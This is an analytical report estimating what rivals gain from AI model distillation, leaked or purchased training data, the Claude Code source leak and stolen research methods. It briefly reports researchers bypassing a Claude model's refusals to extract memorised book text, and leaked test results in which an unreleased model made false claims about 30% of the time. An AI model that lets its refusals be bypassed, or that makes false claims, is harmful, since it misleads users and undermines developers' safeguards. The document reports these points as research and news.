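The assumption could easily be several times too high or too low, because a grade may need only a few tokens while a long programming task can run to tens of thousands. But the agencies describe billions of tokens from millions of exchanges, which fits an average in the thousands per exchange.

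These amounts are tiny for pretraining but very large for post-training. Sixteen million exchanges are 20 times the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. At 2,000 tokens each, they would contain more than 200 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues' largest dataset, and about a third as many as the selected mixture that more than doubled an Olmo 3 model's mathematics score.

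The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek look too few to explain much. DeepSeek used more than five times as many samples to train the student models it distilled from R1, although it could have collected more exchanges from OpenAI's models or through accounts that Anthropic didn't find.

The data would also be cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000. Training the hypothetical model on them once would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) = 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost less than $20,000 at Olmo 3's price and efficiency. However, the distilled data is useful only if the student model has already been pretrained. This requires either a successful pretraining run, which costs about $11 million for the same model, or someone else's open weights.

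### How much distillation explains

The agencies believe that distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that it is the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Toner testified in April, five months before the advisory, that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind. She considers other factors at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other kinds of theft.

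Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July, according to The Straits Times. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some critics call the American complaints hypocritical because American companies trained models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security treats this as a serious objection but still supports sanctions.

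DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had not intentionally added OpenAI's outputs to the final stage of V3's pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly. This is hard to avoid for anyone who trains on recent web pages, and it makes the distinction between deliberately distilled models and other models less clear.

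R1-Zero is good evidence for Toner's view. By DeepSeek's account, it started from V3's base model, received no examples of reasoning to imitate, and went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning alone. If that is accurate, most of the improvement didn't come from copying another model's solutions during post-training. But the base model was trained on plenty of reasoning from the web, some of it probably written by ChatGPT, so DeepSeek may still have benefited from OpenAI's work.

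The timing also fits badly with distillation as the main cause. In a chart reproduced by SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a general capability score fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", by which time much of that progress had probably happened. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, during the campaigns. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP cautions that such scores can't separate distillation from Chinese developers' own progress.

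The agencies may have secret evidence, but the reason they give in public is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies could do. Some of the traffic may not have been for training, since the agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code for ordinary programming.

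On the public evidence, Toner's view is more convincing for these companies as a whole. Distillation could still account for a large part of a particular skill, such as using tools or writing software, especially in a smaller model. A distiller also depends on whoever trains the teacher model. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Competitors also can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally.

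### What providers do about it

Providers first limit what customers can see. OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Libon and colleagues report that Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4. Showing only summaries withholds the most useful training material, but it also makes it harder for ordinary users to check how a model reached its answer. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* says that being able to inspect a model's reasoning increases users' confidence.

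Providers also watch for unusual traffic. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic looks for such patterns and exchanges information with other companies. Because fraudulent accounts often posed as students, security researchers and start-ups, it has also tightened identity checks for all applicants from these groups.

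Toner warns that many countermeasures will probably flag legitimate customers too. Because distillers are rare, even a detector that seldom makes mistakes can flag more legitimate customers than distillers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distiller accounts and almost 100,000 legitimate ones. The provider can wrongly flag fewer customers by requiring several signs of distillation before it acts, but it will then miss more distillers.

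A newer approach alters a model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. Antidistillation sampling, for example, favours tokens that are likely to harm the student's training. Libon and colleagues report that, on school mathematics problems, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. Few paying customers would accept such a loss of accuracy. The same researchers point out that these defences have mostly been tested against distillers who collect each answer once and train on it unchanged. A determined company would try harder, so the published results are probably close to the best case for the defender.

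*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a method that tries to spare ordinary customers by changing the style of an answer only when the request looks malicious. The paper reports that the method mostly keeps answers correct and adds little delay, whereas many earlier methods need extra computation for every answer. The agencies similarly recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Both approaches depend on identifying the right accounts. A customer misidentified as a distiller may never find out that their answers are slightly worse, so they may not know to complain, as they would if the provider had blocked their account.

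Anthropic appears to have tried a related technique. Its leaked Claude Code software included a feature that secretly added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. Libon and colleagues classify this feature as a defence against distillation.

Competitors can obtain some conversations without creating suspicious traffic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers buying conversations from third parties harder to stop than collecting them directly. If genuine customers held those conversations for their own purposes, the provider has no unusual pattern to detect. Vicuna's developers used conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, so they didn't need to send OpenAI any requests.

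## If training data leaks

A leaked dataset is less immediately useful than a leaked model because a thief must first train a model on it, which requires compute and a training team. Data that took paid specialists months to write helps a thief more than data anyone can get for free.

### From web pages to practice tasks

A rival would gain almost nothing by stealing raw web text, because Common Crawl, a non-profit, has been copying web pages for years and gives the copies away. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023 into a public pool of 240 trillion tokens, 12 times what the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model needs. The pool takes up 370 terabytes when compressed. A developer's private collection might include some pages that have since disappeared or that block crawlers, but a rival that stole it would still have to filter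 all of it.

Curation turns raw text into a training set by filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. A rival with the finished set can skip that work, while one with only the recipe can repeat it on text it has collected itself. Either still has to pay for the training run.

Developers also train on text that other people own. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its discussions. A rival that stole such data would avoid the fee but would have no licence, so it would have to hide what it had used. A leak of pirated books would save a rival very little, since anyone can find the same copies online. It would mainly hurt the developer that used them, by giving the copyright owners evidence. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

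Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, describes several forms of expert data. A doctor might rank a model's diagnoses, write an example answer for the model to imitate, or draw up a marking scheme that breaks "a good diagnosis" into separate criteria. In one test of professional work, the marking schemes average 29 criteria per task. A rival that gets this data saves the specialists' fees and the time spent recruiting them, but it still needs a pretrained model good enough to learn from the data.

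Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are more elaborate. Developers build or buy RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a vendor that makes a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a marking scheme for the slides a model makes in it. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code and the record of its bugs and fixes. The model gets the code with a bug still in it, and the grader checks whether the model fixed it.

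Laboratories outsource much of the work of building environments because a lot of it is routine, such as copying websites, according to SemiAnalysis. A thief would avoid that work, and also the work of correcting graders that reward the wrong behaviour, but would still need chips for the model's attempts. ChinaTalk cites a study in which such attempts took up more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning.

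The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the thief's model. In DeepSeek's method for R1, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training relies on the differences between their scores. If each attempt either passes or fails, and the model passes with probability p, the chance that all 16 get the same score and teach it nothing is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

A model that passes a task 30% of the time has about a 0.3% chance of failing all of 16 independent attempts. If it passes only 1% of the time, that chance rises to 85%. Tasks designed to stretch a frontier model may therefore be nearly useless for training a much weaker one.

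### What better curation is worth

When one published model beats another, it is usually hard to tell whether the cause is better data, a better design or more compute. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of data by running 416 experiments in which they trained models on differently curated datasets and scored them on up to 53 tests. They used five scales, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and kept the architecture, training code and number of tokens fixed within each scale.

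Their best filter was a surprisingly simple program that judges a page by its words and pairs of words. The team trained it to distinguish ordinary web pages from about 200,000 examples of good text, then kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, and an employee could reveal which ones worked best in one sentence. A model trained on the chosen pages scored 35.7 on the team's main measure, on which random guessing scores 0, when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum.

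The table compares models trained on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, an earlier public dataset of educational web pages, and with Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on private data. The FLOP column uses the rule of six.

| Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Main score | Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 41.9 | 37.3 |
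| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline with added code and mathematics | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Meta's private data (Llama 3 8B) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57.6 | 66.2 |

The compute multiplier over Llama 3 8B is 7.2 × 10²³ / 1.1 × 10²³, or about 6.6. This probably overstates the benefit of the data, because Meta trained a small model for so long that the last trillions of tokens added little. Meta might have got a similar score with far fewer tokens. Li and colleagues also admit that their model was weaker at programming and mathematics.

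The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is fairer because the same team trained both models in the same way. DCLM-Baseline gave slightly better scores with half the tokens, so its multiplier was a little over 2. For the hypothetical model, that would cut the cost of the pretraining run from $11 million to about $5.5 million. The gain equals about eight months of progress at the historical pace.

But a stolen recipe is useful only insofar as it beats the public ones, which keep improving. Nvidia's *Nemotron-CC*, presented in 2025, reports that models with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU with its data than with DCLM-Baseline. The Nvidia team also noted that discarding 90% of the text leaves too little for long training runs. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of what the hypothetical model uses. The team combined several filters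 and had a language model rewrite some of the pages, and the resulting dataset has four times as many unique tokens from real pages as DCLM-Baseline.

A rival can also find good filters by experiment fairly cheaply, though the hard part is thinking of the right ones to test. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets on models with 1.4 billion parameters closely matched the ranking on models five times larger. Each smaller run took 240 chip-hours, so testing 100 filters would cost about $48,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

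A thief who learned only a developer's mixing proportions could make a good dataset worse by applying them. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources raised the main score of models trained on C4, an older and less carefully filtered dataset, by 2.2 points, but lowered it by 1.2 for models trained on DCLM-Baseline.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to produce data for developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Kim reports that it had more than 30,000 of these specialists by October 2025. It paid them an average of $85 an hour, and more than $1.5 million a day in total.

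In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The code collected login details. The AI startup Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). On 30 March, another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

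The allegedly stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks cyberattacks. *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* also lists a 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of files such as video interviews, passport scans and other identity documents.

We can therefore tell very little from the archive's total size about how much expert data it contains. A million written examples would take up about 6 gigabytes, only 0.15% of the total, so the archive would be about the same size whether it held a great deal of Mercor's written work or none. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. These samples don't establish that the group had any customer's dataset.

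Lapsus$ allegedly asked for $1 million and reserved the right to sell the data to others. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter compares this with the $1.5 million Mercor pays its contractors every day and suggests a buyer could get data worth many times its price. He also says nobody knows how much of the stolen material was expert data. The low price might equally mean that the group had little a developer would want, or that few developers would risk buying stolen data from a criminal gang.

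Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, reportedly for an indefinite period. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its own datasets, according to Benzinga. Meta didn't explain its decision, but The Next Web (2026) infers that it was worried about its training methods. That is plausible because a customer's instructions to Mercor describe which skills it wants to improve and how it will judge them. Meta might instead have paused as a precaution because it didn't yet know what the hackers had.

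One class action sought damages for more than 40,000 people whose personal data the Mercor breach had allegedly exposed. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing The Wall Street Journal, mentions a further claim that Mercor trained its customers' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor called the accusations speculative.

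The breach did no lasting damage to Mercor's value. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company told investors in July it had at least one offer at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. But the public still does not know whether the hackers had any customer's expert data or whether anyone bought what they had.

Outsiders may also have learned customers' plans without a break-in. Former employees told Forbes that North Korean operatives had worked for Mercor under stolen identities, some on projects for Anthropic and other American laboratories. According to CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*, this let the operatives see what training data those laboratories were collecting.

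### Ordering the same kind of data

Chinese developers can often just buy American expert data. Anna Tong's investigation for Forbes found that Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing supply Chinese companies as well as American ones. According to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, industry sources estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The customers include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but selling this data faces few legal obstacles.

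The $500 million covers every kind of labelling, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the sources gave no separate figure for RL environments. The vendors depend on China to very different degrees. AfterQuery reportedly earns half its $100 million annual revenue there.

Mercor earned 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forbes. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive put the share at less than 1% in December. The two figures may cover different periods. The chief executive confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but rejected competitors' accusations that it helps those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor seems to want more of this business, since it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor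 Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Much of what these vendors sell was never secret, because they offer off-the-shelf datasets to many buyers. An extra copy costs almost nothing to supply, and a dataset loses value as models improve, so vendors have good reason to sell it quickly and widely. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights. Even then, the vendor's staff can use what they learned when they work for other customers. If the grader in one customer's PowerPoint environment rewarded ugly slides, they can avoid the same mistake in the next customer's version.

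Interconnected argues that China has no full data industry to supply its laboratories, and Lawfare also calls the industry underdeveloped. One reason is that making this data requires compute as well as specialists. Vendors use frontier models to generate material and judge other models' attempts, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on its employees.

But the Chinese industry is growing quickly. In November 2026, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* reported that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the rumoured investors. Developers were paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for each record of a user's actions. A complete record of how someone did a piece of work could cost about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400).

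Prices like these limit what a leak can be worth. To a rival, stolen data is worth no more than the cost of ordering an equivalent, plus whatever the rival gains by having it sooner. Suppose a specialist needs ten hours to write and check one task with its marking scheme, at Mercor's average of $85 an hour. Ten thousand tasks would cost $8.5 million in fees, before the vendor's margin. That is a little less than the cost of pretraining the hypothetical model, so a company that can afford the training can probably afford the data too.

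Knowledge of which data works is harder to buy than the data itself. Huxiu reports that developers have begun training models with and without purchased data to test it, and that they blacklist vendors whose data is bad. Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic to avoid wasting compute on bad ones. A list of what a leading developer bought, kept and discarded could save a rival more than any single dataset on it, though the list might fit on one page.

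### What models repeat from memory

Some training data also gets out through the finished model, because language models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of doing this for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, since 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5. The model had memorised almost nothing from most other books.

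At least some older commercial models have the same weakness. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced as much as 95.8% of a book, but only after the researchers bypassed its refusals. They recovered only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which soon refused to continue.

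These rates apply to very famous books, which appear on the web in many copies and quotations. A model can't hold most of its training text this way. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the hypothetical model could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. Excellent compression, to one bit per character, would shrink its 80 terabytes of training text to about 10 terabytes. So even if the model stored nothing else, it could hold less than 5% of the text. The researchers tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so this is only a rough guide to a model hundreds of times larger.

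Extraction also works best for someone who already has the text. The researchers used a book's opening to prompt the model and the whole book to check the result. Without a copy, it is hard to tell a memorized passage from an invented one. Extracted passages don't show how the developer filtered its web pages or in what proportions it mixed them. They can show that a particular book was in the training data, which matters more to the book's copyright owner than to a rival developer.

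Expert data may be more exposed than web text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues found that models readily reproduced material from post-training, often with small changes that a search for exact matches would miss. A base model trained on the extracted material recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance. The study used open models, whose training data could be checked, and closed models might reproduce less. But the result suggests that a company distilling a rival's model may be collecting some of the rival's expert data without knowing it.

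## If code or research methods leak

"Leaked source code" can mean a harness, the code that trains a model and serves it to customers, or the research insights behind either. A harness makes a finished model more useful but contains little that would help a rival train a new one. Training and serving code gets more work out of thousands of chips, so it is valuable mainly to someone who has that many. A research insight may take up a few lines of that code or not appear in it at all, and anyone who learns it can apply it to every later model.

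### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness that lets a Claude model read files, run commands and edit code on a customer's computer. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a debugging file in a routine update. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the file gave access to the tool's complete source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. The leak included no model weights.

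Anthropic blamed human error and withdrew the update. By then, developers had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code*. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that the company sent takedown requests for thousands of copies. An early version of the tool had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

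Outsiders were most interested in how Claude Code handles memory. The tool always shows the model a short index of what it has learned about a project, and each entry points to a file that the tool loads only when needed. Complete records of earlier sessions stay on disk, where the tool can search them for particular lines. This keeps the prompt short during long tasks. According to VentureBeat (2026), the model is also instructed to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code.

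The code also revealed some of Anthropic's plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes dozens of switches for features that seemed finished but had not reached customers, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Comments in the code included test results for an unreleased model, codenamed Capybara. Its eighth version made false claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version. These results could show a competitor where Anthropic was having trouble, but not how to train a better model.

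Within hours of the leak, the developer Sigrid Jin used AI to rewrite Claude Code's core design in another programming language, according to Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*. Jin published the result as Claw Code. Futurism reports that users copied it almost 100,000 times, though that figure doesn't measure how many people used it for real work.

### Did competitors gain anything lasting?

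The best evidence comes from *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses, using the leaked copy for Claude Code, and examines how rival harnesses changed between April and July 2026. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks, the points at which a customer's own scripts can run. It also added a feature that imports a customer's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source harness, adopted Claude Code's plugin format.

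The timing is consistent with the leak having influenced these changes, but none of them required the leaked code. Customers need to know the hook names and plugin format to use them, and their session files are on their own computers. OpenHands also copied how Claude Code separates the fixed part of its prompt from the part that changes, which avoids repeated computation. This separation is less visible, but a customer could probably work it out by recording what the tool sends to Anthropic.

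Competitors also had plenty of other code to study, because OpenAI, Google and Mistral were already developing their own programming harnesses in public. Even a simple harness can do well. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, and its developers report a score of over 74% on a set of real programming problems, against a reported 72.7% for Claude Code. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show that the smaller harness is better, but they suggest that most of Claude Code's 500,000 lines serve purposes other than solving such problems, such as safety, error recovery and a pleasant interface.

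Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Lin and others had software improve a very basic harness. The improved harness scored 71.9% on the same problems. Long-term memory contributed 5.6 percentage points and better tools 3.3, while changing only the model's instructions lowered the score. Claude Code's memory design may therefore have been one of the more useful parts of the leak, but a competitor could find a good design by experiment.

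Nobody has shown that rivals used the leak to build similar tools for a fraction of the research budget, as VentureBeat claimed at the time they could. The leak may have saved some engineers a few weeks, and competitors may have copied unreleased features without anyone noticing. But the leaked code was soon outdated. It was version 2.1.88, and by July Anthropic had reached 2.1.206. Barbaste and colleagues found that details such as the number of tools went out of date within weeks, while the basic structure of a harness changed much less.

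### Training and serving code

A leak of training code would help a rival more directly, but only up to a limit. The Olmo 3 and Apertus training runs both got about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from each chip-hour. The theoretical maximum for an Nvidia H100 chip at the usual 16-bit precision is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, so even perfect code could get only about 3.2 times as much from the same chips. The realistic gain is much smaller because no large training run comes close to the maximum.

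Code that handles crashes well has a smaller effect. Delays took up about a fifth of Olmo 3's pretraining time, so code that prevented all of them would have given a compute multiplier of about 1.25.

Public code further reduces the value of a leak. Nvidia publishes software for training models on thousands of chips, and DeepSeek released several of its programs for training and serving large models in early 2025. Stolen code helps a thief only where it works better than this public code, and only after the thief has adapted it to different chips and networks.

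In the best-known theft in this area, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, took large volumes of confidential information while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Toner notes that in January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, an American law against stealing trade secrets. Much of the material concerned the TPU, Google's AI chip. The Justice Department's indictment also listed software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

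For a company designing its own chips, such files could save years of trial and error. Someone using Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of the software, though the ideas for dividing work among chips might still be useful. The conviction established that Ding took the files, but not that anyone used them to build a competing system.

### Why a method can be worth more than a model

A stolen method can keep improving the thief's later models, so it can stay useful longer than a stolen model, which soon falls behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This method helped turn language models that only continued text into useful assistants. A company that had stolen it before its inventors published it could have improved every language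 model it trained from then on, though the theft would not have given it a new model to run.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on training compute and steals a method with a compute multiplier of 2. It can get the same results for $50 million a year, or keep spending $100 million and train models that would otherwise have cost $200 million. The benefit lasts as long as the method is better than what the developer would otherwise have found or read about. By comparison, stealing the weights of the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model brings a one-time saving of about $11 million for the pretraining run, plus the cost of the research needed to develop the model.

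The same method has no direct value to someone who spends nothing on training, but a thief without chips could still sell it to a company that has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that some insights don't need a large budget. For example, a small team could use techniques for post-training or building a harness to improve an open-weight model without pretraining anything.

### How fast methods improve

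One way to value secret methods is to ask how long competitors would need to develop equally good ones. The most widely used estimate of the pace of progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text and how much compute their developers had used. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or roughly threefold, each year.

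A year's lead at that rate would cut the hypothetical model's pretraining compute from 6 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its cost from $11 million to about $3.7 million. The run would still take 1.8 million chip-hours. A thief with 16 chips, enough to run a stolen copy of the model, would need about 13 years to finish it. A company with 4,096 chips could finish in under three weeks instead of eight.

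Other estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models by their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. Few models take all the same tests, so the researchers placed models and tests on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, the researchers could estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test.

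Once models are on the same scale, researchers can estimate how much less compute later models need to reach a given capability. The research institute Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. That figure is only a rough guide, because the bottom of the range would mean methods had not improved at all. Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute the leading companies use, because the companies don't disclose it.

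In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the compute a developer needs to match a capability someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Hypothetical run with a year's lead | Time for others to match a twofold advantage |
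|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Predicting text | About 3 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, central figure | Scores on many tests | About 6 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, full range | Scores on many tests | 1 to 50 | 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | Never to 2 months |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher | Catching up with an existing capability | 16 to 60 | 3.8 × 10²³ to 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 to 2 months |

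The last column assumes steady progress and that the owner finds nothing new in the meantime. Faster progress makes a year's lead more valuable, but each insight loses its value sooner. If methods improve sixfold a year, a trick that halves the cost of training is worth about five months of progress.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Predicting text depends mostly on pretraining, while test scores also improve with better post-training and with training on material that resembles the tests. Besides inventing better methods, a developer that is catching up can read published research, distil a stronger model and concentrate on skills that others have shown to be achievable. The figure of 16 to 60 therefore probably includes a lot of help unrelated to stolen secrets. For pretraining methods, threefold is the safer starting point, though it may also be too high.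 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a critique by Whitfill, who thinks the total gain behind that estimate may be overstated by a factor of ten.

### The same insight on a small budget

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same result. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. The benefits also overlapped. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design.

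The missing gains seemed to come from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The LSTM, an older design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The researchers estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

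Another example is a correction that fits in one sentence. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that this advice put too much into size and that developers should increase both in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. For very small models, the two pieces of advice lead to almost the same result.

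The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in total. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the correction a factor of 3.7. Together these make about 1,300, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else they counted. These totals depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTMs were smaller still. But the experiments clearly show that a compute multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another.

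A leaked insight may therefore be much more useful to a large laboratory than to a start-up, even if both fully understand it. Its value also depends on what the recipient already does. The transformer was an enormous improvement over LSTMs, but a developer that already uses transformers would gain nothing from learning about them. Five stolen tricks with multipliers of 1.5 each would give a combined multiplier of 7.6 if their gains multiplied fully, but they would probably deliver less, especially to a company that had already found two of them.

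### Methods that leave in messages and memories

The New York Times revealed in 2024 that an intruder had gotten into OpenAI's internal messages the year before. According to the newspaper, the intruder saw details from an online forum where employees discussed their work but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's leaders believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

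Outsiders can't estimate the compute multiplier from this theft because nobody has said which discussions the intruder read. The messages might have included an important idea, or they might have been mostly remarks that made little sense without the code they referred to. Whatever the intruder learned has probably lost most of its value since, though a competitor who received it in 2023 could have used it then.

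Ideas also move when researchers change jobs, which Toner says happens frequently. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential information about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to get its source code and its knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied the accusations.

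The complaints show what xAI considered valuable, but not whether OpenAI's models improved. A company can search its records for copied files, but it is much harder to show that a researcher suggested an experiment because of something they had seen at a previous employer. The researcher may not know either, since someone who has watched a dozen training runs fail will avoid certain settings without remembering which run they learned this from.

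Some of this know-how is hard to pass on even when its owner wants to. A written recipe can give the learning rate at each stage of training, but it can't cover every fault that might occur on another company's chips. An experienced engineer can tell whether a sudden rise in errors will pass or whether the team should return to an earlier checkpoint. A wrong guess on a large run could waste days of work on thousands of chips.

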